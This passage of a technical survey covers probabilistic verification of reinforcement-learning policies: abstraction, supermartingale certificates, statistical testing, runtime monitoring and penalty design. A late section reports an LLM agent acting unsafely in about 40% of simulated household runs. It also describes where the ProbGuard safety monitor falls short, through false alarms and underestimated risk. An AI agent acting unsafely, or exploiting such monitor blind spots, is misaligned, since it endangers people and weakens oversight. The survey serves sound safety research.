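In that example, the network's choice made the path impossible. Sometimes the environment does, for instance when a path requires the robot to drive through a wall. Two paths can also each be possible, but not from the same starting state. If two paths to failure each have a probability of 3%, their sum exceeds a 5% limit. But if one can only start with a full battery and the other only with a low one, no single starting state has a failure probability of 6%. The program then splits the starting region to separate the two paths. Either the environment or the network's choices can prevent paths from sharing a starting state, so the method must test for four kinds of spurious counterexample.

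Each round either settles the question or separates at least two states that were in the same region. The process must end because the state variables in this method are whole numbers within fixed limits, so there are finitely many states. In the worst case, though, it ends only when every state has its own region. The method also gives upper and lower bounds without a time limit. The upper bound comes from the abstract model, and the lower bound comes from paths that the program has confirmed from a common starting state. If some outcomes in the environment have no assigned probabilities, both bounds refer to the worst case.

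Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of planning task and policy, in which an agent stacks blocks, slides puzzle tiles or delivers packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the program narrowed the failure probability to a range of at most five percentage points in 16 of the 32 cases. Some examples:

| Task | Neurons per layer | Failure probability | Time |
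|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 32 | 25–27% | 33 seconds |
| Four blocks | 64 | 17–19% | 2.1 hours |
| Six blocks | 32 | 27–30% | 4 hours |
| Eight-tile puzzle | 32 | 10–100% | stopped at limit |

The lower bound on the failure probability was at least 10% in all 32 cases, so every policy would violate a 5% requirement. In ten of the 16 finished cases, the policy failed at least 95% of the time. The experiments show that the method can prove a policy unsafe, which boxes and interval MDPs cannot do, but it never proved a failure probability of a few percent or less. In some of the unfinished cases, the program was analyzing sets of more than 10,000 abstract paths, each with a small probability.

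Existing model checkers did much worse on these tasks. Vinzent and colleagues rewrote the networks in the input languages of five tools, including PRISM and Storm. Only Storm succeeded, on one of the six-block cases, taking 180 seconds where the new method took less than 80. In all other cases, the tools ran out of time or memory. The comparison puts these tools at some disadvantage, since they had to treat the network's internal arithmetic as part of the model. COOL-MC, which runs the network outside the model checker, was not among the five, though it would still have to list every state the policy can reach.

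### Certificates

A certificate replaces the list of states or regions with a single function V, which gives every state a number. V works like a danger level: it is low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe, and under the policy it tends to fall. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a version called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that, with probability at least p, the system reaches a target without entering an unsafe state first. V has to meet four conditions:

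1. V(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(s) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
3. V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(s) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, the unsafe level is 1/0.05 = 20. Finding such a function proves that at most 5% of runs become unsafe before they reach the target.

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with one dollar, never goes into debt and plays only games that lose money on average. If the gambler reached 20 dollars more than 5% of the time, their average result would be more than one dollar, which is impossible in such games. A quantity that never rises in expectation is called a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits how often it can reach a high level.

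The proof takes only a few lines. Write λ for the unsafe level 1/(1 − p), and let Mₜ be the value of V after t steps, frozen as soon as the run reaches the target or V reaches λ. By condition 4, the expected value of M never rises, and by condition 2, it starts at no more than 1. So after any number of steps T,

E[M_T] ≤ 1.

In runs where V has reached λ by then, M_T is at least λ. In all others, it is at least 0 by condition 1. Therefore

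λ · Pr(V reaches λ within T steps) ≤ E[M_T] ≤ 1,

and the probability is at most 1/λ = 1 − p. Since this holds for every T, it also holds without a time limit. By condition 3, a run cannot become unsafe without V reaching λ.

It remains to show that the other runs eventually reach the target. Each step before the freeze lowers the expected value of V by at least ε. This expected value starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so the expected number of steps before the freeze is at most 1/ε. Therefore, with probability 1, a run either reaches the target or has V reach λ, and the second happens with probability at most 1 − p. If the requirement is only to avoid unsafe states, this last argument is unnecessary, and it is enough that V does not rise in expectation.

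The two-route robot shows how the conditions separate a safe policy from an unsafe one. For p = 0.95, set V(fall) = 20 and V(goal) = 0. On the long route, the expected value after one attempt is

0.891 · 0 + 0.009 · 20 + 0.10 · V(long) = 0.18 + 0.10 · V(long).

With V(long) = 0.5, this is 0.23, so V falls. With V(fork) = 1, V also falls from the fork to the long route, and all the conditions hold. On the short route, the expected value is 1.8 + 0.10 · V(short), which is below V(short) only if V(short) is greater than 2. But V must also fall from the fork, where it is at most 1, to the short route, so no certificate exists. In general, V(s) divided by the unsafe level is an upper bound on the failure probability from s. This bound plays the same role as the claimed values that a simple program can check for a finite chain, but V can be a formula covering infinitely many states.

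The conditions cannot prove complete safety by this route. With p = 1, the unsafe level would be infinite.

### Finding a certificate and checking it

Earlier methods used convex optimization to search for polynomial certificates. This works only if the environment and the policy are also polynomials, which excludes most neural policies. Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network and find it by alternating between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the network to satisfy the conditions at a set of sample states, and the verifier checks whether they hold everywhere. If not, the verifier returns the states where they fail, and the learner trains on those too. This loop can leave the policy fixed or adjust it along with the certificate. If it adjusts the policy, the guarantee applies only to the adjusted policy.

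The verifier cannot test infinitely many states one at a time, so it covers the state space with a grid and tests one point per cell. To extend the result to the rest of the cell, it uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. In the version by Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, the test at a grid point x is

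E[V(next state from x)] < V_low − τK,

where V_low is a lower bound on V over the whole cell and τ is the cell size. K is a combined limit, calculated from the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the environment and the policy. The term τK is a safety margin: even if V behaves as badly as K allows between the grid points, it still falls in expectation everywhere in the cell.

Suppose V is at least 3.00 in a cell and the expected value after one step from its center is 2.90. The margin must then be smaller than 0.10. If K is 5, cells smaller than 0.02 are small enough, but if K is 50, they must be smaller than 0.002. Making cells ten times smaller in every direction multiplies their number by 100 in two dimensions and by 10,000 in four. Whether the check is feasible therefore depends largely on K.

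Strict requirements make K large. Between the starting states and the nearest unsafe state, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p), so it must be steep somewhere. Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V. It has to be at most 0 at the start and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) in unsafe states. If the starting and unsafe regions are one unit apart, the Lipschitz constant of the certificate must be at least as large as shown here:

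| p | Unsafe level of V | Lipschitz constant of V | Lipschitz constant of ln V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

With the new function written as W, the fourth condition becomes ln E[exp(W(next state))] ≤ W(s) − ε. This is harder to meet than an ordinary fall in expectation, because the exponential gives extra weight to the rare outcomes where W jumps up. In practice, the gain from the lower level outweighs this difficulty. Badings and colleagues also found a way to compute tighter limits on the Lipschitz constants of neural networks, since exact values are infeasible to calculate and earlier limits were loose. Their verifier also makes cells smaller only where this could turn a failed test into a passed one. In their experiments, the combined method consistently verified requirements of up to 99.9999%, or one failure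 in a million runs, which is orders of magnitude stricter than earlier methods could verify.

Such results assume that the environment and the policy have finite Lipschitz constants, so a small change in the current state cannot make the next state jump. They also assume that the state space and the random disturbances are bounded, which excludes Gaussian noise unless it is truncated. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) points out a further assumption, that the system never leaves the region on which V is defined. Many systems have no bounded region that they never leave. One solution is to require V to be at or above the unsafe level everywhere outside the region as well, so that leaving it counts as a failure.

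The loop can fail to find a certificate even when one exists, so a failure is little evidence that the policy is unsafe. Cao and colleagues compared several sets of conditions on small systems with two variables. For a predator-prey model, polynomial certificates took about six seconds to prove a success probability of at least 90%. The neural loop found no certificate for that model under any of the conditions tried. They allowed the loop only ten rounds and very small networks, so a longer search might have succeeded.

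Without extra assumptions, a system can meet its requirement even though no certificate satisfies the conditions Cao and colleagues examined. For systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) constructed conditions that cover all requirements in LTL. They proved that a certificate exists whenever such a requirement holds with probability 1. For lower probabilities, a certificate can come as close to the actual probability as desired. Angles and speeds cannot be numbered in this way, so the proof does not cover pendulums or cart-poles.

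Reach-avoid certificates can also be combined to cover longer tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) breaks a task into stages, such as reaching a door and then a desk without touching the walls, and trains a policy and a certificate for each. In the worst case the failure probabilities add up, so five stages with a limit of 1% each give a limit of 5% for the whole task. For this reason, the method includes a tighter bound for each stage and avoids certifying stages that the overall requirement doesn't depend on.

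### Value functions as certificates

Training a separate certificate network may sometimes be unnecessary. Many RL algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives the expected discounted return from each state under the current policy. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, the value function contains a certificate.

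The simplest case is a robot that has to visit a charging station again and again. It gets a reward of 1 at every step it spends at the station and 0 elsewhere. Let U(s) be the value function. Away from the station there is no immediate reward, so the value is just the discounted expectation of the next one:

U(s) = γ · E[U(next state)], or E[U(next state)] = U(s)/γ.

As γ is less than 1, U rises in expectation until the robot arrives. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the function

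W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(s)

is never negative and falls in expectation until the robot is at the station, as a certificate should. If the robot needs at most H steps on average to get there from anywhere, W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 20, that is about 0.008.

To cover all of LTL, Abate and colleagues use a standard translation of a formula into a small automaton that runs alongside the system and tracks what has happened so far. The requirement then becomes a list of pairs (A, B), each meaning that if the run visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often. For each pair, in expectation, W must fall by a fixed amount in states in A but not B, must not rise in states outside both, and may rise in states in B.

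They give two suitable rewards. One is 1 in B and in all states from which the run will never visit A or B again. Finding those states is usually unrealistic, although the charging station has none. The other reward needs only the specification. It is positive in B and negative in the rest of A, and the return is discounted only in those states. The positive reward must be large enough relative to the penalty. In their example, where γ is 0.99 and the system needs at most seven steps, a reward of 10 against a penalty of 1 is sufficient. Unlike the rewards in the section on logical requirements, these are used to prove something about an existing policy, so the policy need not have been trained on them.

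The theorems assume that the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, that the engineer knows a set of states the system never leaves, and that there is a uniform limit on the average time the policy takes to make progress. The first assumption is the most restrictive. The robot on the long route meets a 5% requirement because it falls in 1% of its runs, but its value function would not provide a certificate that it never falls.

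Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight specifications, such as "reach zone b and never fall into a hole", they took one policy that always satisfies it and one that does not. They then computed the exact value functions by solving a system of linear equations. The certificates were valid for all the satisfying policies and for none of the others. PRISM confirmed the result, computing a satisfaction probability of 1 for each satisfying policy and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the rest.

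A model checker can handle a finite grid directly, so the experiments confirm the theorems but solve no new verification problem. The potential benefit is in continuous systems, where a neural network would have to learn the value function from sampled runs. Errors in the learned function could then break the conditions, and how to find and repair such errors is an open question. However, they could not lead to a false guarantee, because the conditions apply to W itself. If a verifier confirms that the conditions hold in every state, the policy meets its specification regardless of how W was obtained, and nobody has to check the assumptions about the policy's speed.

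### Dimension, horizon and tightness

Both routes require much more computation as the number of state variables grows. With 100 cells along each axis, a grid has 10,000 cells for a pendulum (two variables), 100 million for a cart-pole (four), and a trillion for a system with six variables. A neural certificate stays compact as variables are added, but the grid on which the verifier checks it grows. Boxes can cover less of the state space, because the program creates them only where the system can go within the time limit, while a certificate must satisfy its conditions throughout the space. Predicates can be more efficient than either, because a single predicate may separate two kinds of behavior even in a system with many variables.

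Certificates are better than boxes for long horizons. Each box contains some states that the system cannot reach, and these errors accumulate because each box is computed from the one before. Žikelić and colleagues give this as the reason why such methods suit only fixed, finite horizons, because the model has to grow with the length of the run to stay accurate. Joining short guarantees together does not help much. If the failure probability is up to 1% in each seven-step period, the bounds for the roughly 143 periods in a 1,000-step episode add up to more than 100%. Each period would also have to begin in a region that the guarantee covers. A certificate avoids these problems because its conditions concern only a single step and are the same at every step, so a certificate that meets them is valid for any number of steps. Predicate abstraction also works without a time limit, but so far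 only for systems with whole-number variables.

The routes also differ in how much they show about the actual failure probability. An interval MDP gives an upper bound that may be far too high, and the cruise-control results show how much it depends on the shape and size of the regions. A certificate proves only the threshold it was trained for. If the loop succeeds at 95%, an engineer can try again at 99%, but if it fails, the policy, the certificate network or the grid could be at fault. Only predicate abstraction bounds the failure probability from below as well as above, so only it can show that a policy needs repair and not just a finer analysis.

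All of these results depend on equations that describe the environment, and engineers rarely know the exact values of constants in those equations, such as friction or wind strength. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, treat unknown constants as additional state variables that never change. A certificate for the enlarged system then proves the requirement for every value in a given range. They tested this on random walks with unknown drift and noise levels. The technique is automatic only for systems with polynomial equations, and each unknown constant adds a dimension to the state space. The engineer still has to know the form of the equations and a range that contains the real values.

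## What can be guaranteed without a trusted model of the environment?

Model checking and certificates start from a model of the environment, written as a list of transitions or as equations. Engineers often have no such model, or have one they don't trust. They can still run the policy, in a simulator or on the real machine, and derive a statistical guarantee from the outcomes they observe.

### Counting failures

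The simplest method, statistical model checking, runs the fixed policy many times, counts the failures, and computes a bound on the failure probability. It needs no access to the network's weights, and the number of states doesn't matter because the method never lists them.

If a policy fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is 4.95%. A policy that fails in more than 1% of runs would therefore complete 299 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time, so observing no failures in 299 runs supports a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the reliability of the test, not the probability that this particular policy is safe.

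| Limit | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

The number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit on the failure probability. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million runs, which would take 57 years on a single robot at ten minutes per run. Certificates have proved limits this strict without any test runs, but only for systems with known equations.

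A good policy can also fail such a test. On the long route, the robot falls in 1% of its runs, which meets a 5% requirement, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a fall. A longer test can allow some failures. With 181 runs, up to four falls still support "at most 5%", and the robot passes about 96% of the time. The engineer has to choose the length in advance. Suppose she plans 59 runs, sees one fall and extends the test to 93 runs, the right number for a test that allows one fall. She no longer has 95% confidence, because a policy that fails in exactly 5% of runs would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time.

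To estimate a failure probability rather than test a limit, an engineer can use Hoeffding's inequality. It gives the number of runs needed for an estimate to be within ε of the correct value with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a failure probability to within ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 18,445 runs. This number is sufficient for any failure probability, so it is more runs than necessary when failures are rare. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. After five failures in 500 runs, the interval ranges from 0.3% to 2.3%, so 500 runs give about the same precision.

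Budde and colleagues also found that many tools use intervals that are wrong more often than their stated error rate, usually because they approximate the count by a normal distribution. The textbook version, the Wald interval, has zero width when there are no failures. If each test sends the robot along the long route 50 times, the robot never falls in 60% of tests, and the tool then reports a failure probability of exactly 0. A 95% interval therefore misses the correct value in most tests. Even the exact interval becomes unsound if a program recalculates it after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough.

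### What the count assumes

The calculation treats the runs as independent draws from one distribution. If a worn motor makes falls more likely one day, 299 runs on another day contain less information than the formula assumes. Each run also needs a clear result, such as the robot reaching the goal or falling. If a system keeps running, the engineer cannot observe that it never fails, and so has to set a time limit or know when failure has become impossible.

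The guarantee holds only if the policy stays the same and the team did not use the same test to select it. Suppose a team tests 20 policies that each fail in slightly more than 1% of runs, and deploys any that completes 299 runs without a failure. The probability that at least one passes is about 64%. Testing the selected policy again on new runs avoids this problem.

The deployment environment must also match the test environment. Suppose the robot falls in 1% of runs on a dry floor and 50% on a wet one. If the floor was dry in every test but is wet in 10% of later runs, the failure probability is 0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 50% = 5.9%. More test runs on the dry floor would not reveal this. If the engineer can justify a limit on how often untested conditions occur, adding that limit to the bound from the test gives a valid but pessimistic bound. For example, if the test gives a bound of 1% and at most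 2% of runs occur in untested conditions, the failure probability is at most 3%.

Simulators make it practical to run a policy many times, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator rather than the real environment. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes this approach, called deep statistical model checking. The trained network picks the actions while a program simulates the MDP. The example is a simplified racing game where a car must reach the goal without hitting a wall. The network can be a black box, but the method still requires an executable model of the environment.

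### Learning the transition probabilities

Counting failures lets an engineer check one requirement for one policy. If the engineer records every transition instead, they can use the same data to build a model and check several requirements or policies.

Suppose 1,000 attempts on the long route produce 891 goals, 9 falls and 100 cases where the robot ends up where it began. With 97.5% confidence each, the probability of a fall is at most 1.70% and the probability of staying put is at most 12.0%. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, because the two 2.5% chances of error add up to at most 5%. In the worst case they allow, the failure probability is

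0.0170 / (1 − 0.120) = 0.019,

or 1.9%. Counting falls directly in the 900 completed runs gives a slightly better bound of 1.7%. The model is looser because it combines two uncertain numbers, but if the engineer samples the short route as well, it also covers every policy that chooses between the two.

In larger models, the intervals form an interval MDP, and a model checker finds the worst case. If the final range is too wide, the program collects more samples and repeats the calculation. Ordinary intervals have to be widened to account for this repetition. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of intervals that stay valid however often the program repeats the calculation. Its tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

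### How an error in one probability grows

An error in a transition probability matters more if the policy uses that transition repeatedly. If f is the probability of a fall per attempt and r the probability of staying put, the robot's failure probability is

x = f / (1 − r).

The factor 1/(1 − r) is the average number of attempts per run, and it multiplies any error in f if r is unchanged. The table shows the effect of underestimating f by 0.001 for three versions of the long route, each with a failure probability of 1%.

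| Probability of staying put | Average attempts | Fall, per attempt | Failure probability | If f is 0.001 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.009 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.001 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0001 | 1% | 11% |

In the last row, an error of one in a thousand turns a policy that easily meets a 5% requirement into one that fails it.

Such slow chains also show how much the choice of interval matters. In the last row, estimating the failure probability to within 0.01 requires estimating f to within 0.0001. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 184 million attempts, or 1.8 million runs, which is a hundred times as many as counting failures directly would need with the same inequality. With the exact interval, about 50,000 attempts (500 runs) are enough, because f is so small.

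Errors can also compound from one state to the next. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) proves a worst-case bound on the final error. The bound includes a factor of 1/p raised to a power that grows with the number of states, where p is the smallest transition probability. For ten states and p = 0.1, this factor is at least ten billion. The bound shows that enough data will give any desired precision, but it is far too pessimistic for planning an experiment.

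### Distilled models

A table of transition counts is impossible when states include speeds and angles, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, train a neural network to compress each state into a code of 9 to 16 bits. Some of the bits record labels such as "unsafe", so the compression cannot lose them. The method also learns the probabilities of moving from one code to another, which gives a finite model that a model checker can analyze. Finally, it trains a simpler policy that imitates the original but sees only the codes. The guarantees apply to this distilled policy, which is therefore deployed in place of the original.

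The quality of the model depends on its transition error L, the average distance between the distribution of next codes in the environment and the one the model predicts. If γ is the discount factor, the discounted probability of an event such as a failure differs between model and environment by at most

γL / (1 − γ)

on average over the situations that the distilled policy encounters. An upper bound on L can be estimated from ordinary runs. About 33,400 steps are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 99.5% confidence.

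In their follow-up paper, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, replaced the training objective with one that reduces L directly. They then computed failure probabilities for five control tasks with γ = 0.99. The last column of the table applies the formula to their results:

| Task | Codes | Upper bound on L | Discounted failure probability in the model | Bound on its error |
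|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0% | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.2% | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 7.0% | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 3.5% | 53.4 |

These bounds are uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing the failure probability to within 0.01 would require L to be at most about 0.0001. Part of the problem is that the estimate of L is 0.5 even when the environment moves to either of two codes with equal probability and the model predicts exactly that. The models may therefore be much better than the bounds suggest, and the distilled policies earned about as much reward as the originals. But the 3.2% for CartPole is a learned model's prediction, and the proof does not guarantee its accuracy.

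Averaging the learned model's error over visited states can also hide large errors in states that were rarely visited. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Because the robot rarely visited the shortcut during training, even a large error there would hardly raise the average.

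### Monitoring a certificate in use

A certificate proved from equations can become invalid when the real system doesn't follow them. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to detect this during operation. A monitor observes a single run and tests whether the certificate's value still falls in expectation, as the proof requires. One step is not enough to tell, because the value may rise by chance even when the certificate is valid.

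The monitor tests the certificate by betting that its value will rise more than it should. It starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a share λ of its wealth to stake before each step. The step's score W is positive if the value ended up higher than the certificate's condition allows on average, and is never less than −1. The monitor then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. While the condition holds, the expected score is at most 0, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow in expectation. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 to 1/20, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

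In one of their examples, a robot moves 1 centimeter toward its target with probability 3/4 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4 (taking the unit of distance as a meter). The certificate is the distance to the target, which falls by half a centimeter per step on average. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step −1/4, so the expected score is

1/4 · 3/4 − 3/4 · 1/4 = 0.

On a slope where the robot slips half the time, the expected score is 1/4. With a stake of 0.5, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the robot slips 30% of the time, even the best constant stake needs about 470 steps.

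The right stake is unknown, so the monitor predicts the next score from past ones. It can weight them all equally, favor recent ones, or favor those from nearby states. In a building's heating system, an 8% heating loss broke the certificate's condition in about a quarter of the observed states. The monitor that favored nearby states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. The other two never did, because good scores elsewhere cancelled out the bad ones. When the loss was 12%, the median delay fell to 732 observations. In another system, where the controller's corrections were 5% too weak, the condition failed at every step, but no monitor raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs. When the corrections were 20% too weak, all three monitors raised an alarm in every run.

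Across tests of 16 neural certificates under changed conditions, the same nearby-state monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the other monitors in about 11%. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is still valid. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound on the detection delay for lasting violations, but when the average score is 0.01, this bound guarantees 95% detection only after about 480,000 observations. A system can fail before the monitor has gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm. An alarm shows that the proof no longer applies, but the failure probability may still be within its limit.

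### Language-model agents

Large language models (LLMs) that act as agents, for example by controlling a household robot or using software tools, are the hardest current case. Their states include text and conversation history, and nobody has equations for how users, websites or the model itself will respond. Transformers, the networks behind LLMs, also violate the assumptions that many existing verifiers rely on, as Marzari and colleagues note.

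*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to predict danger. An expert chooses a few true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false is a state of the chain. The program counts the transitions between states and adds 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that those missing from the data do not get probability 0. For example, suppose the agent left a state 30 times and four next states are possible, including an unsafe one it never entered from there. The estimated probability of entering the unsafe state next is then 1/34, or about 3%. PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from each state. During operation, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt when this probability is below a threshold θ.

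The household experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and a simulator:

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping early prevents most unsafe behavior, but its main drawback is that fewer tasks are completed. The warning is the better compromise. It reduces unsafe runs to about a third of their original number and completed tasks to four fifths.

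Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. In all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the monitor raised an alarm up to 38.66 seconds beforehand. But the 38.66-second warning required θ = 0.7, and at this setting the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.5, it raised one in 75% of the safe scenarios. Only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms, and at that setting the warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, with 0.34 seconds before one of the collisions.

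None of these results is a probabilistic guarantee. Each chain was learned from only 30 runs, and an event that occurs in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in a sample that small. By the paper's calculation, estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving chains and 530 to 100,000 for the household chains. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 runs would also be enough to estimate this probability to the same precision by simply counting failures.

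More runs would not fix a poor choice of statements. In the paper's stove example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and the chain records only whether the limit has passed. An agent that left one minute ago is in the same state, with the same predicted risk, as one that left nine minutes ago. The abstractions used for verification also group situations, but they use the worst case in each group. A learned chain averages over the group, so its prediction can be too low for the most dangerous situations. The paper acknowledges that its error bounds do not cover this underestimate. Interventions are a further difficulty because an agent that receives warnings may behave differently from the one in the recorded runs.

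Very little other work attempts this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in LLM agents, and classified only ProbGuard as based on a probabilistic model. That count may be slightly too low, because a repeated search found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed. One of them, ShieldAgent, uses probabilities, but to judge which safety rules are relevant to an action, not to predict how likely a run is to fail.

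## How large must a penalty be to make the best policy safe?

The methods described so far check a policy after training. Designers also try to make policies safe during training, most often by penalizing the agent for reaching an unsafe state. If the penalty is too small, the policy that earns the most reward still risks reaching one. The required size depends first on whether the agent can avoid unsafe states with certainty.

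### Systems without randomness

Even in a deterministic system, where each action has exactly one outcome, a policy that only avoids unsafe states one step ahead can reach a state from which failure is unavoidable. A car that is too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent the collision. A safe policy therefore has to stay inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. The car left the kernel when its braking distance became longer than the distance to the pedestrian.

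Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty is always large enough by comparing states inside the kernel with states outside it. A safe policy inside the kernel never pays the penalty, so the penalty's size does not affect its return. Outside the kernel, every run ends in failure, so raising the penalty lowers the return of every policy without limit. Once the penalty is large enough, even the best state outside the kernel is worth less than the worst state inside it, and an optimal policy never leaves. Raising the penalty further does not change that policy. It earns as much reward as any safe policy can, so it is also optimal for the original task with the safety constraint. The proof needs a fixed limit on how long a system outside the kernel can take to fail, because discounting would otherwise shrink the penalty to almost nothing.

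In one of their examples, a robot takes five seconds to cross a shelf and loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, and then it breaks. Rewards lose 63% of their weight with every second of delay. If the fall takes one second, a penalty above 4.4 for breaking keeps the robot on the shelf. If the fall takes five seconds, the penalty must be above 295, because the robot earns reward for longer and the penalty arrives later.

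The threshold also depends on the reward for the task itself. In another example, a satellite has to settle at a target distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues divided its positions and speeds into a grid and computed the penalty needed with three different rewards:

| Reward for the task | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at rest at the target distance, 0 elsewhere | any above 0 |
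| 1 anywhere near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and a deduction for using the thruster | 136 |

With the second reward, a satellite already moving too fast to stay in range still earns points as it passes the target. With the third, a safe but slow correction can lose more points than a quick failure. Both rewards look reasonable, but a penalty of 1 would be far too small for either.

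### A formula for the penalty

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a penalty that is always sufficient in a deterministic system. Suppose an unsafe action, one that leaves the viability kernel, leads to failure within H steps whatever the agent does next. Suppose also that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

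The most an agent can earn after an unsafe action is r_max for H steps, followed by −C forever:

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ) / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay in the kernel forever. In the worst case it earns r_min at every step, which gives

r_min / (1 − γ).

The safe action is better if the second number is larger than the first. Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

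The table shows the result for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The last column gives the equivalent one-time penalty, which is the sum of all discounted penalties from the moment of failure.

| Steps to failure, H | Penalty per step, C | Equivalent one-time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 23,200 | 2.3 million |

If H is too small, the penalty can be useless. Suppose an engineer assumes H = 10 but failure can take 100 steps. An agent could then earn up to 63 points before failing and lose the equivalent of only 4. If the safe alternative earns nothing, the optimal policy still leads to failure.

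Engineers rarely know H. It is the longest time that any sequence of actions can delay an unavoidable failure, so finding it requires knowing which states make failure unavoidable and what the system does from each of them. For the car, H is at most the time it takes to brake to a stop. A delivery drone that has flown too far to return on its remaining charge can stay in the air for thousands of steps. In some models, H doesn't exist. Massiani and colleagues point out that a common model of walking robots contains states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps, although real robots and people do not fall like that.

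One solution is to penalize an earlier event by also counting the drone's point of no return as unsafe. The penalty then arrives as soon as the drone passes that point, and H is small again. But the designer has to know where the point is.

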